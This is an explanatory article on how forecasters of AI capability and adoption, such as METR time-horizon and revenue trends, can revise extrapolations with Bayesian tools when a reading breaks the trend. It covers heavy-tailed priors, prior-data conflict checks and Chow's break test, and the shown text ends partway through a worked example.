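# Updating forecasts of AI progress and adoption when the trend turns out wrong

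## How a trend in AI progress becomes a forecast

Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how capable AI systems will be at a later date, how many people and firms will use them, and how much companies will earn from selling them. Nobody has a theory that predicts these things from first principles, so many forecasters extrapolate. They take a quantity measured over a few years, calculate its growth rate, and assume the growth will continue.

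The method is crude, but it works well for long stretches and fails when the trend changes. In 2025 and 2026, several AI trends broke or appeared to break, mostly upward, and each time forecasters had to decide how much of the old forecast to keep. A result far above the trend line may be a measurement error or the start of faster growth. Bayesian statisticians, who treat a forecast as a set of probabilities to revise as data arrive, have tools for making this decision. A forecast from January 2026 shows why those tools are useful.

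### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has long written about how soon advanced AI might arrive, published her predictions for the end of the year. One was for the longest 50% time horizon recorded by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the record by 31 December was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely in practice, "probably" about 40 hours.

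From 2019 through 2025, the record horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. At that pace, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent models seemed to be improving faster, though it was hard to be sure, so Cotra set her median a bit higher, at 24 hours.

On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with an estimate of about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with ten months left. By 5 March she had posted *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, in which she called her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

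METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact. Cotra knew this, and she based her fourfold increase in the forecast on results from individual tasks rather than on the 12-hour estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten more months of progress to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that the best models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

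METR ran out of long tasks soon afterwards. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, growth has stayed exponential for some capabilities, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

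### What the series measure

Kwa, West and colleagues set out METR's procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models pass the short tasks more often than the long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

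$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*, σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A time horizon is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over large differences in how well the model does on tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,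 and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons elsewhere can be far shorter. For visual computer use they can be 40 to 100 times shorter, according to a note on the measure's limits by METR (2026). Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with records of how AI performs inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figure upward, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

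The effect on an extrapolated forecast depends on whether that gap is in level or in growth. Suppose horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but double just as fast. Then real work trails the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and the forecast still holds, but with a later date. Kwa and colleagues found a small version of this, in which models did worse on messier tasks but the trend over time was similar. Naam claims that the growth differs too, and that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would imply. That would damage the forecast more, though a few months of data from one company is a short series.

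The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with another weakness of AI tests, which is that models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops telling them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

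where $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores at once, so two models can have comparable numbers without ever having taken the same test. The price is the assumption that one number can describe a model.

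In January 2026 the top ECI score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169 for December, which extends that trend by a year. The units of the ECI are arbitrary, but Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15.5 points a year would be about three doublings. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report estimating that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

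Forecasters track adoption through revenue, user numbers and the share of firms that use AI. They usually annualise revenue by multiplying one month's figure by twelve. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI was $30.5 billion in December 2025. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. Unlike the other series, the share of firms has a ceiling of 100%, so its growth must eventually slow.

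### From readings to a line

Once there is a series, the usual next step is to take logarithms. If a horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is $h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

$$\log_2 h = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{t}{d}$$

which is a straight line in *t*. Its slope, 1/*d*, is the number of doublings per month. A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis therefore means a constant doubling time, and a line that bends upward means that the doubling time is shrinking.

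Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the horizons of leading models by ordinary least squares, with each model's release date as *t*. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and both fitted much worse.

Forecasters don't need to take the logarithm of the ECI, because the logistic function has already stretched its scale and the index rises roughly in a straight line.

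Doubling times make growth rates look closer together than they are. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, points out that doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, while doubling every 3.5 months means growing about ten times. The last column of this table starts from the time horizon of Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, which was 4 hours 49 minutes, and extends the trend 13 months to the end of 2026.

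| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth per year | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 17 hours |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 5.3 times | 29 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 46 hours |
| 3.5 months | 3.4 | 11 times | 63 hours |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 times | 97 hours |

Cotra's percentiles can be converted into doubling times in the same way. Her figures of 15, 24 and 40 hours correspond to doubling times of about eight months, a little under six months and a little over four months. She therefore gave a one-in-five chance to doubling times shorter than the last of these. Two weeks later, METR (2026) released a revised task suite, on which the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days.

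A logarithmic scale treats a move from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. The first tenfold move is therefore much easier than the second. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed the range where difficulty hardly rises in the same years that progress seemed to speed up. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from how the scale measures progress.

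### Updating on one reading

Cotra revised her forecast by judgment. Bayes' rule can be used to revise a forecast with explicit numbers, and a simplified version of her problem is enough to define the terms.

Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 thinks the horizon is equally likely to double every seven months or every four. This is her *prior*, the belief she holds before seeing new data. Opus 4.6 then arrives two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its horizon would be 6.2 hours on the seven-month trend and 7.4 hours on the four-month trend. Because measurements are noisy, she assumes the measured horizon will fall within a factor of two of the trend 95% of the time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of half a doubling.

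The reading is 12 hours, which is 0.96 doublings above the slow trend and 0.69 above the fast one. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true. Under the bell curve, 12 hours is about 2.4 times as probable if the four-month trend is true as it is if the seven-month trend is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 2.4 to 1. Her *posterior*, the belief she holds after the data, is 71% for the four-month trend and 29% for the seven-month one.

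Her *predictive distribution* is the probabilities she gives to data she has not yet seen. She gets it by averaging the predictions of both trends, using their current weights. In January she would have given a 57% chance that the year-end reading tops 24 hours, and after Opus 4.6 she gives it a 74% chance.

So she updates on the surprise, but much less than Cotra did. One reason is that the two trends had diverged very little after ten weeks, and it is hard to distinguish 6.2 hours from 7.4 with a noisy measurement. The other is that 12 hours fits neither trend well. Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses she started with, which include neither a three-month doubling time nor a sudden jump. Cotra in effect added a hypothesis of this kind.

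### Noise, slope and a change of trend

A trend forecast can miss because individual measurements scatter around the trend line, because the line has the wrong slope, or because the process stops following that line.

In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that the luck of which tasks are in the suite often shifts a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are also rough. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and METR had only estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. If METR counts Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon drops from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance is better, because the fitted curve becomes steeper. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Many of these errors shift all the models' horizons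 in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend line more than any single horizon.

An error in the trend's slope produces a larger error in the forecast the further ahead it runs. At the ends of the interval for the doubling time, 166 and 240 days, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be 25 or 15 hours. Over five years, it would grow by a factor of about 2,000 at the faster rate and about 195 at the slower one.

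The standard formula for a straight-line forecast puts these two kinds of error together. If *n* past points scatter around the line with variance $s^2$, the variance of the forecast error at a future date $t^*$ is

$$s^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^* - \bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}\right]$$

where $\bar t$ is the average date of the past points. The 1 stands for the noise in the new reading. The other terms stand for uncertainty about the line, and they grow with the square of the distance from the data. Nothing in the brackets stands for a change in the slope itself. The derivation takes it for granted that one line produced all the old points and will produce the new one.

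Ho and colleagues' data show what happens when that is false. Over the whole period, capability grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the line one kink, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 a year before and 0.69 after. Both rates fall outside the interval, which describes an average of the two periods, so a forecaster who trusted it would have been too high for the early period and a little too low for the late one. The kink is uncertain, because the same search gave a false positive in 38% of simulated series that had no acceleration. But when they cut off their data at September 2024 and extrapolated, the forecast also came out too low, probably because companies had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

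In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the length of task that OpenAI's model can do without first writing out its reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The test was close to its ceiling and the new estimate is imprecise, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the median forecast for 2028.

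A forecaster can add the possibility of such changes to a forecast by hand. For example, a forecast made in January 2026, with a seven-month doubling time and the same measurement noise as before, has a median of 17 hours for the end of the year and a 95th percentile of 31 hours. If the forecaster adds a one-in-ten chance that growth has just doubled in speed and a one-in-ten chance that it has halved in speed, the median stays at 17 hours but the 95th percentile rises to 63 hours.

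Those one-in-ten chances are invented, and fitting a line to the data doesn't give better ones. METR's series covers seven years and contains perhaps one break, which is very little evidence of how often breaks happen, so the estimate has to come from the forecaster's prior.

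## What a prior does when the data contradict it

A forecaster who suspects that a trend may break has to put that suspicion into her prior, and how she does so determines how much a surprising result changes her forecast. Suppose two forecasters expect the same growth, allow the same ordinary margin of error and see the same surprising result. The one who thought the measurement might be badly wrong now forecasts about sixfold growth a year, while the one who thought her own belief might be badly wrong forecasts about 11-fold.

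The numbers behind that comparison are made up for illustration. The forecaster expects time horizons to grow by 2 doublings (fourfold) a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so she gives about 95% probability to growth between 1 and 3 doublings a year. New data then suggest growth of 4 doublings (sixteenfold) a year, with a standard error of 0.5 doublings.

### A compromise between two bell curves

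If her prior and the measurement noise both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the posterior is also normal. Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when the posterior keeps its form in this way. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the update in terms of *precision*, which is one divided by the variance:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_1 = \sigma_1^2\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

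The prior has centre $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the reading is $x$ with standard error $\sigma$, and the posterior has centre $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The posterior's precision is the sum of the prior's and the reading's, and its centre is the average of $\mu_0$ and $x$, weighted by precision. In the example, the prior and the reading each have a precision of 4, so they get equal weight and the posterior is centred midway between them, at 3. Its precision is 8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35.

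Before the data came in, the forecaster thought there was about a 2% chance of growth of 3 or more doublings a year, which is at least eightfold. If growth really were 3 doublings a year, a reading of 4 or higher would also turn up only about 2% of the time. Yet she now thinks 3 is the most likely value, and her 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.7 excludes both the rate she originally believed in and the rate the data gave. In *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression*, Gagnon regards such a compromise as undesirable.

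The compromise is still correct if her assumptions are. Under a bell curve, the log of the probability falls with the square of the error. If growth is 3, her prior and the data are each wrong by two standard deviations. If growth is 2 or 4, one of them is exactly right and the other is wrong by four standard deviations. Two errors of two standard deviations are about 55 times as probable as one error of four, so growth of 3 is much more probable than 2 or 4.

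The narrowness is harder to accept. The posterior is tighter than either the prior or the data, and it would be just as tight if the reading had been 2, because the formula for $\sigma_1$ does not contain $x$. To see why, write the log of the prior density and the log of the likelihood, leaving out constants, and add them:

$$-2(\mu-2)^2 - 2(\mu-x)^2 = -4\left(\mu - \frac{2+x}{2}\right)^2 - (x-2)^2$$

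Each term on the left is a parabola in the growth rate $\mu$. Their sum is a steeper parabola, however far apart their peaks are, and its steepness sets the posterior's width. The disagreement between the forecaster and the data appears only in the last term, which does not depend on $\mu$. That term lowers the whole curve equally, so it disappears when Bayes' rule rescales the curve to make the probabilities add up to one. A reading of 10 would leave her expecting 6 doublings a year, with the same standard deviation of 0.35.

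This happens because she claimed to know both standard deviations exactly. Murphy also works through the case where the noise variance is unknown and the data have to inform it. The posterior estimate of the variance is then

$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac{1}{\nu_0+n}\left[\nu_0\sigma_0^2 + \sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 + \frac{n\kappa_0}{\kappa_0+n}(\mu_0-\bar x)^2\right]$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is now her prior guess at the noise variance, $n$ is the number of readings, $\bar x$ is their average, and $\nu_0$ and $\kappa_0$ say how many readings her prior guesses about the variance and the centre are worth. The last term contains the gap between the prior and the data. Suppose her guess at the variance is 0.25 and worth three readings, and her guess at the centre is worth one. A single reading of 2 leaves her with a standard deviation for growth of 0.43, a reading of 4 with 0.83, and a reading of 6 with 1.5.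 So the surprise does widen her forecast. Its centre still sits halfway between the prior and the reading, because this model stretches her uncertainty about growth and the measurement noise by the same factor.

### Heavier tails

To let either the prior or the reading give way, she has to change the shape of the distributions. Student's t distribution looks much like a bell curve near its centre, but its tails, the regions far from the centre, hold more probability. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, its density around a centre $m$ is proportional to

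$$\left[1 + \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\mu-m}{0.5}\right)^2\right]^{-2}$$

Under her normal prior, growth of 4 or more had a chance of about 1 in 32,000. Under a Student's t prior with the same centre and scale, the chance is about 1 in 70, because the t distribution has heavier tails. Its tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

She can use the heavy-tailed curve for her prior, the measurement noise, both or neither. The table gives the growth rate, in doublings a year, at which her posterior peaks for each of three possible readings.

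| Where she puts heavy tails | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Prior | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Measurement noise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 2.2 and 5.8 |

The tails make no difference to the peak at a reading of 3, but they decide the answer at a reading of 4. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, say that people often know a good deal about the centre and spread of a prior but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. They say that priors with light tails, such as the normal, may be called "dogmatic".

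If only the prior has heavy tails, the forecaster in effect assumes that her belief about growth could be far off but the measurement could not. Her posterior peaks at 3.5 doublings a year, or about 11-fold annual growth, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The further the measurement lies from her prior, the less the prior affects her posterior.

If only the noise has heavy tails, she trusts her belief and allows for wild readings. The posterior peaks at 2.5, or 5.7 times a year, also with a standard deviation of 0.53. Her estimate reaches its maximum of about 2.6 at a reading of about 3.4. Beyond that, higher readings move her less because they look more like flukes, so a reading of 6 raises her forecast by less than a reading of 4 does.

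When both the prior and the data have heavy tails, she thinks one of them is badly wrong but cannot tell which. The posterior peaks at 2.5 and 3.5 but is nearly flat between them, with a dip of only 4%. Its standard deviation is 0.80, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 doublings a year, or roughly three- to 22-fold annual growth. If the reading were 6, the dip would be much deeper and she would hold two separate forecasts. *Demonstration of how normal and student-t distributions interact in Bayesian updating* (rmcelreath, 2023) sets up the same four combinations with a wider gap, using a prior centred on 10, an observation of 0, a scale of 1, and 2 degrees of freedom. Two bell curves then give a posterior centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, while two heavy-tailed curves give peaks at 0.2 and 9.8 with almost no probability between them.

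The difference arises because one large error is far less probable than two moderate ones under the bell curve, whereas under Student's t an error of four scale units is not much rarer than an error of three. With Student's t, it is therefore reasonable to suppose that one source is nearly right and the other very wrong.

A. P. Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 laid the groundwork for this theory by studying when the posterior for a single unknown centre drops one source altogether as the gap between prior and data grows. Roughly, the posterior follows the source with the lighter tails. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) describes using heavy tails to resolve a conflict in favour of the source that the modeller finds more credible. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi,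 2012) reviews results for models with one or many centres and scales, and concludes that these do not begin to cover the complexity of the models that people routinely use.

There is a case for using heavy-tailed distributions in AI forecasts, both for the prior and for the noise in the data. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 reached 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, so a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, which is symmetric, describes the noise badly. The prior for the growth rate rests on a short history. A forecaster who uses normal distributions for both claims more knowledge than she has. With heavy tails, however, she may have to publish a forecast too wide to be of much use until more readings arrive.

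### How surprising was it?

The normal posterior doesn't show the conflict, so she has to look for it in her predictive distribution. Before the new data, her uncertainty about growth and the measurement noise each had a variance of 0.25, so her prediction for the reading was a normal distribution centered on 2 with a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71. Several measures of surprise start from this distribution.

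The *tail probability* is the chance she gave to a reading at least as extreme as the one she got. Her reading of 4 is 2.8 standard deviations from 2, and the chance of a reading at least that far away in either direction is 0.5%.

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the predictive density at the observed value. I. J. Good proposed it in 1952 as a way to grade forecasts. Her score on the reading of 4 is −4.6, and the best she could have scored, with a reading of exactly 2, is −0.6. Log scores are mainly useful for comparing forecasts. A second forecaster with the same centre but a much wider prior, with a standard deviation of 2, scores −2.1 on the reading of 4 and would have scored −1.6 on a reading of 2. A wide prior therefore scores slightly lower each time the trend continues (about 1 point here) and much higher when the trend fails (about 2.5 points here).

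Forecasters can get most of that protection for a small loss in score. If the first forecaster puts 90% of her weight on her narrow prior and 10% on the wide one, she loses 0.07 points on a reading of 2 and gains 0.73 on a reading of 4. Over time, the mixture scores better than the narrow prior alone if surprises of this size come more often than about once every 11 or 12 readings.

The *Bayes factor*, which Harold Jeffreys introduced in 1935, is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses gave to the same data, like the 2.4 in the Opus 4.6 example. The Bayes factor for the wide prior over the narrow one is about 12, which matches the difference in their log scores, since $e^{4.57-2.11} \approx 12$. A Bayes factor depends on the alternative someone states, so it is easy to cheat by choosing one to fit the data. A prior centred on 4, written down after seeing the 4, would get a factor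 of 55.

Finally, there is a check on the prior alone. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two ways in which a Bayesian model can fail. In one, the data are surprising whatever the parameter's true value, so the description of how the data arise is wrong. In the other, some parameter values explain the data well, but the prior gave them little or no probability. They call the second *prior-data conflict*. For normal data, with $n$ readings averaging $\bar x$, their check computes

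$$2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{|\bar x - \mu_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2/n}}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one reading this equals the tail probability above. The square root matters, because a forecaster who compared the reading of 4 with her prior alone would find it four standard deviations out, a 1-in-16,000 event, and would overstate the conflict by ignoring the noise in the reading.

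The order of the checks also matters. Evans and Moshonov first test whether the data behave as the model assumes, since it makes no sense to blame the prior if they do not. A single reading cannot be tested this way because it has no scatter. Four readings that averaged 4 and varied by about as much as their standard errors imply would pass. The conflict with the prior would then be clearer, with a tail probability of about 1 in 2,900, but it would matter less because the posterior centre would already be at 3.6. With 19 such readings, the centre would reach 3.9.

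Their main example can be recast as a test of an AI model on ten tasks. The prior for the success rate is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 20, which has a mean of 20% and puts nearly all its weight below 50%. The true rate is 90%, and the simulated model succeeds on nine of the ten tasks. Their check gives a result this extreme a probability of 0.0001 under the prior. The posterior mean is 40%, another compromise that neither the prior nor the data supports.

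Evans and Moshonov compare the posterior with the one a flat prior would give, and ignore the conflict if the difference is too small to matter for the purpose at hand. In this example, the most likely values under the two posteriors differ by 51 percentage points. If 90% of trials kept succeeding, the gap would take about 310 trials to fall to five points. When nobody can collect that much data, Evans and Moshonov suggest using the flat prior, if a suitable one exists, and warn that adjusting the old prior until the conflict goes away is hard to justify.

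Some Bayesians object that a prior is an honest statement of belief, so a conflict with the data gives no reason to abandon it. Evans and Moshonov grant that the forecaster may keep the prior, but they argue that readers still want to know that the conflict exists and how much it affects the conclusions. This is a fairly strong reason to report the conflict in a published forecast.

### Two explanations for one surprise

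If the tail probability is 1 in 200, at least one of the forecaster's assumptions is probably wrong. As the example shows, the tail probability gives no information about which one.

One explanation is that the trend broke. Growth could now be almost anything, so the prior should have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5. Another is that the measurement was bad, with a standard error of 2 instead of 0.5. Under either explanation, the predictive distribution for the reading is normal with mean 2 and variance 4.25, so both give the reading of 4 the same probability and the Bayes factor between them is 1. But they lead to different forecasts. If the trend broke, the posterior mean is 3.9 doublings a year, or growth of about 15 times a year. If the measurement was bad, it is 2.1 doublings, or a little over four times a year.

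A single reading cannot separate these hypotheses, so the forecaster's belief about which is true depends entirely on how probable she thought each was beforehand. Her belief about whether there was a break at all also depends on her prior. Three forecasters who saw the same 1-in-200 event and applied the Bayes factor of 12 would raise their probabilities of a break from 10% to 57%, from 1% to 11%, and from 0.1% to about 1%.

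Rare readings also turn up by chance in a large enough set of series. A forecaster who tracks 50 series should expect a reading this extreme about once in every four rounds of updates, even if every prior and error bar is correct.

A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. If the prior is instead one in a million, 20 readings that each double the hypothesis's odds bring it to about even odds. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid priors of zero *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

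Forecasters break the rule without noticing whenever they set a hard limit. Suppose the forecaster considers every growth rate between 1 and 3 doublings equally likely and rules out everything else. After the reading of 4, she gives a 64% chance to growth between 2.8 and 3, and after four readings averaging 4, more than 97%. She grows more certain of a wrong answer because it is the nearest one she allowed. The forecaster who allowed only seven-month and four-month doubling times would likewise grow surer of four months if the truth were three.

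Evans and Moshonov prove that their check detects the extreme case, where the data support only values that the prior ruled out. The result is then impossible under the predictive distribution. With normal noise, no reading is strictly impossible, so the forecaster instead sees a tail probability that keeps shrinking while her posterior narrows.

### Who decides how heavy the tails are?

The obvious objection to heavy tails is that the forecaster has to assume them with little evidence, because tails describe rare events and short series contain few of them. Nobody can tell from seven years of time horizons whether growth rates follow a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom or with 10, and the choice changes the answer. With heavy tails on the prior and a reading of 4 doublings a year, the posterior peaks at 3.2 doublings with 10 degrees of freedom and at 3.7 with 1, which correspond to growth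 of about nine and 13 times a year.

The complaint is right, but it applies equally to the normal distribution, which is Student's t with infinitely many degrees of freedom. A forecaster who picks the normal is judging that growth of 4 had a 1 in 32,000 chance, and she has no data for that figure either. The normal looks neutral only because it is the default. When the evidence is thin, it seems better to choose the distribution that lets a forecast recover from a mistake.

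She can at least find out whether the judgment matters. If several reasonable choices of tail give about the same answer, as they do for a reading of 3, she needn't worry about which to use. If they don't, her forecast should cover the range of answers. *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) describes a more formal version of this test, which embeds the prior in a larger family of priors and checks whether the data favour a different member. The direction of the difference can show how the original prior was wrong.

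Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979) argued that researchers paid too much attention to outliers and heavy tails, and that they should build models that describe reality better. Errors that persist from one observation to the next and data measured on the wrong scale can do as much harm as outliers. AI series have both problems. METR's choice of tasks shifts many models' horizons in the same direction, and Fithian's work suggests that human time is an uneven scale of difficulty. Heavy tails help with neither problem. A heavy-tailed noise distribution usually gives each reading a separate chance of being a fluke. If one fault in the task suite inflates ten readings together, they will agree with one another, and the forecaster's estimate will move nearly all the way to the wrong growth rate.

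## Telling a break from an outlier, a changed yardstick or a bending curve

A forecaster can't tell what caused a surprising reading from that reading alone, but the readings before and after it often help. Suppose horizons have doubled twice a year, METR measures a new record-holder every three months, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of half a doubling. A new model's horizon is then measured at 1.5 doublings above the trend, or 2.8 times as long as the trend implied. For each of five possible causes, the table shows how many doublings above the old trend the neighbouring readings would be without noise.

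| Cause | 6 months before | 3 months before | Surprise | 3 months after | 6 months after | 9 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-time jump in level | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth doubled nine months before the surprise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Curve that keeps steepening | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| S-curve that is levelling off | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

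Growth at twice the old speed takes nine months to get 1.5 doublings ahead of the trend line, so the two readings before the surprise should already have been above it. An S-curve is harder to tell from a one-time jump, because the two stay within 0.3 doublings of each other for nine months after the surprise, and that difference is too small to see through this much noise.

Two more causes come from measurement. If METR has changed its tasks, the new readings will look like a jump in level, but the old models' readings will shift too when METR scores them on the new tasks. The other cause is that charts of the frontier usually show only record-holders, and a record is partly luck. If five models have the same true horizon, the highest of their readings will on average be 0.58 doublings, or about 50%, too high.

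A total can also speed up because its mix changes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. The sum of two steady exponentials with different growth rates always curves upward on a logarithmic chart.

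### One line or two

The standard test for a break is one that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all *n* readings and adds up the squared errors, which gives $S_1$. Then she picks a date, fits one line to the readings before it and another to those after it, and adds up the squared errors again, which gives $S_2$. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she has to ask whether they fit better than chance would explain:

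$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

The numerator is the improvement in fit divided by two, the number of extra coefficients. The denominator is the remaining noise divided by the number of readings minus four, the number of coefficients fitted. If there was no break, *F* is usually near 1, and with 17 readings and bell-curve noise it exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied the test to choosing good experiments, a skill that matters for AI research. Each AI model proposes experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a second AI, the same one for every model, codes and runs them. A run can use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and took the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. A model's *compute multiplier* is the computing time the baseline needs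 to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

They fitted the trend to 17 leading models. One line through the logarithms leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, and two lines leave 4%. Put into the formula, those rounded figures give

$$F \approx \frac{(0.18-0.04)/2}{0.04/13} \approx 23$$

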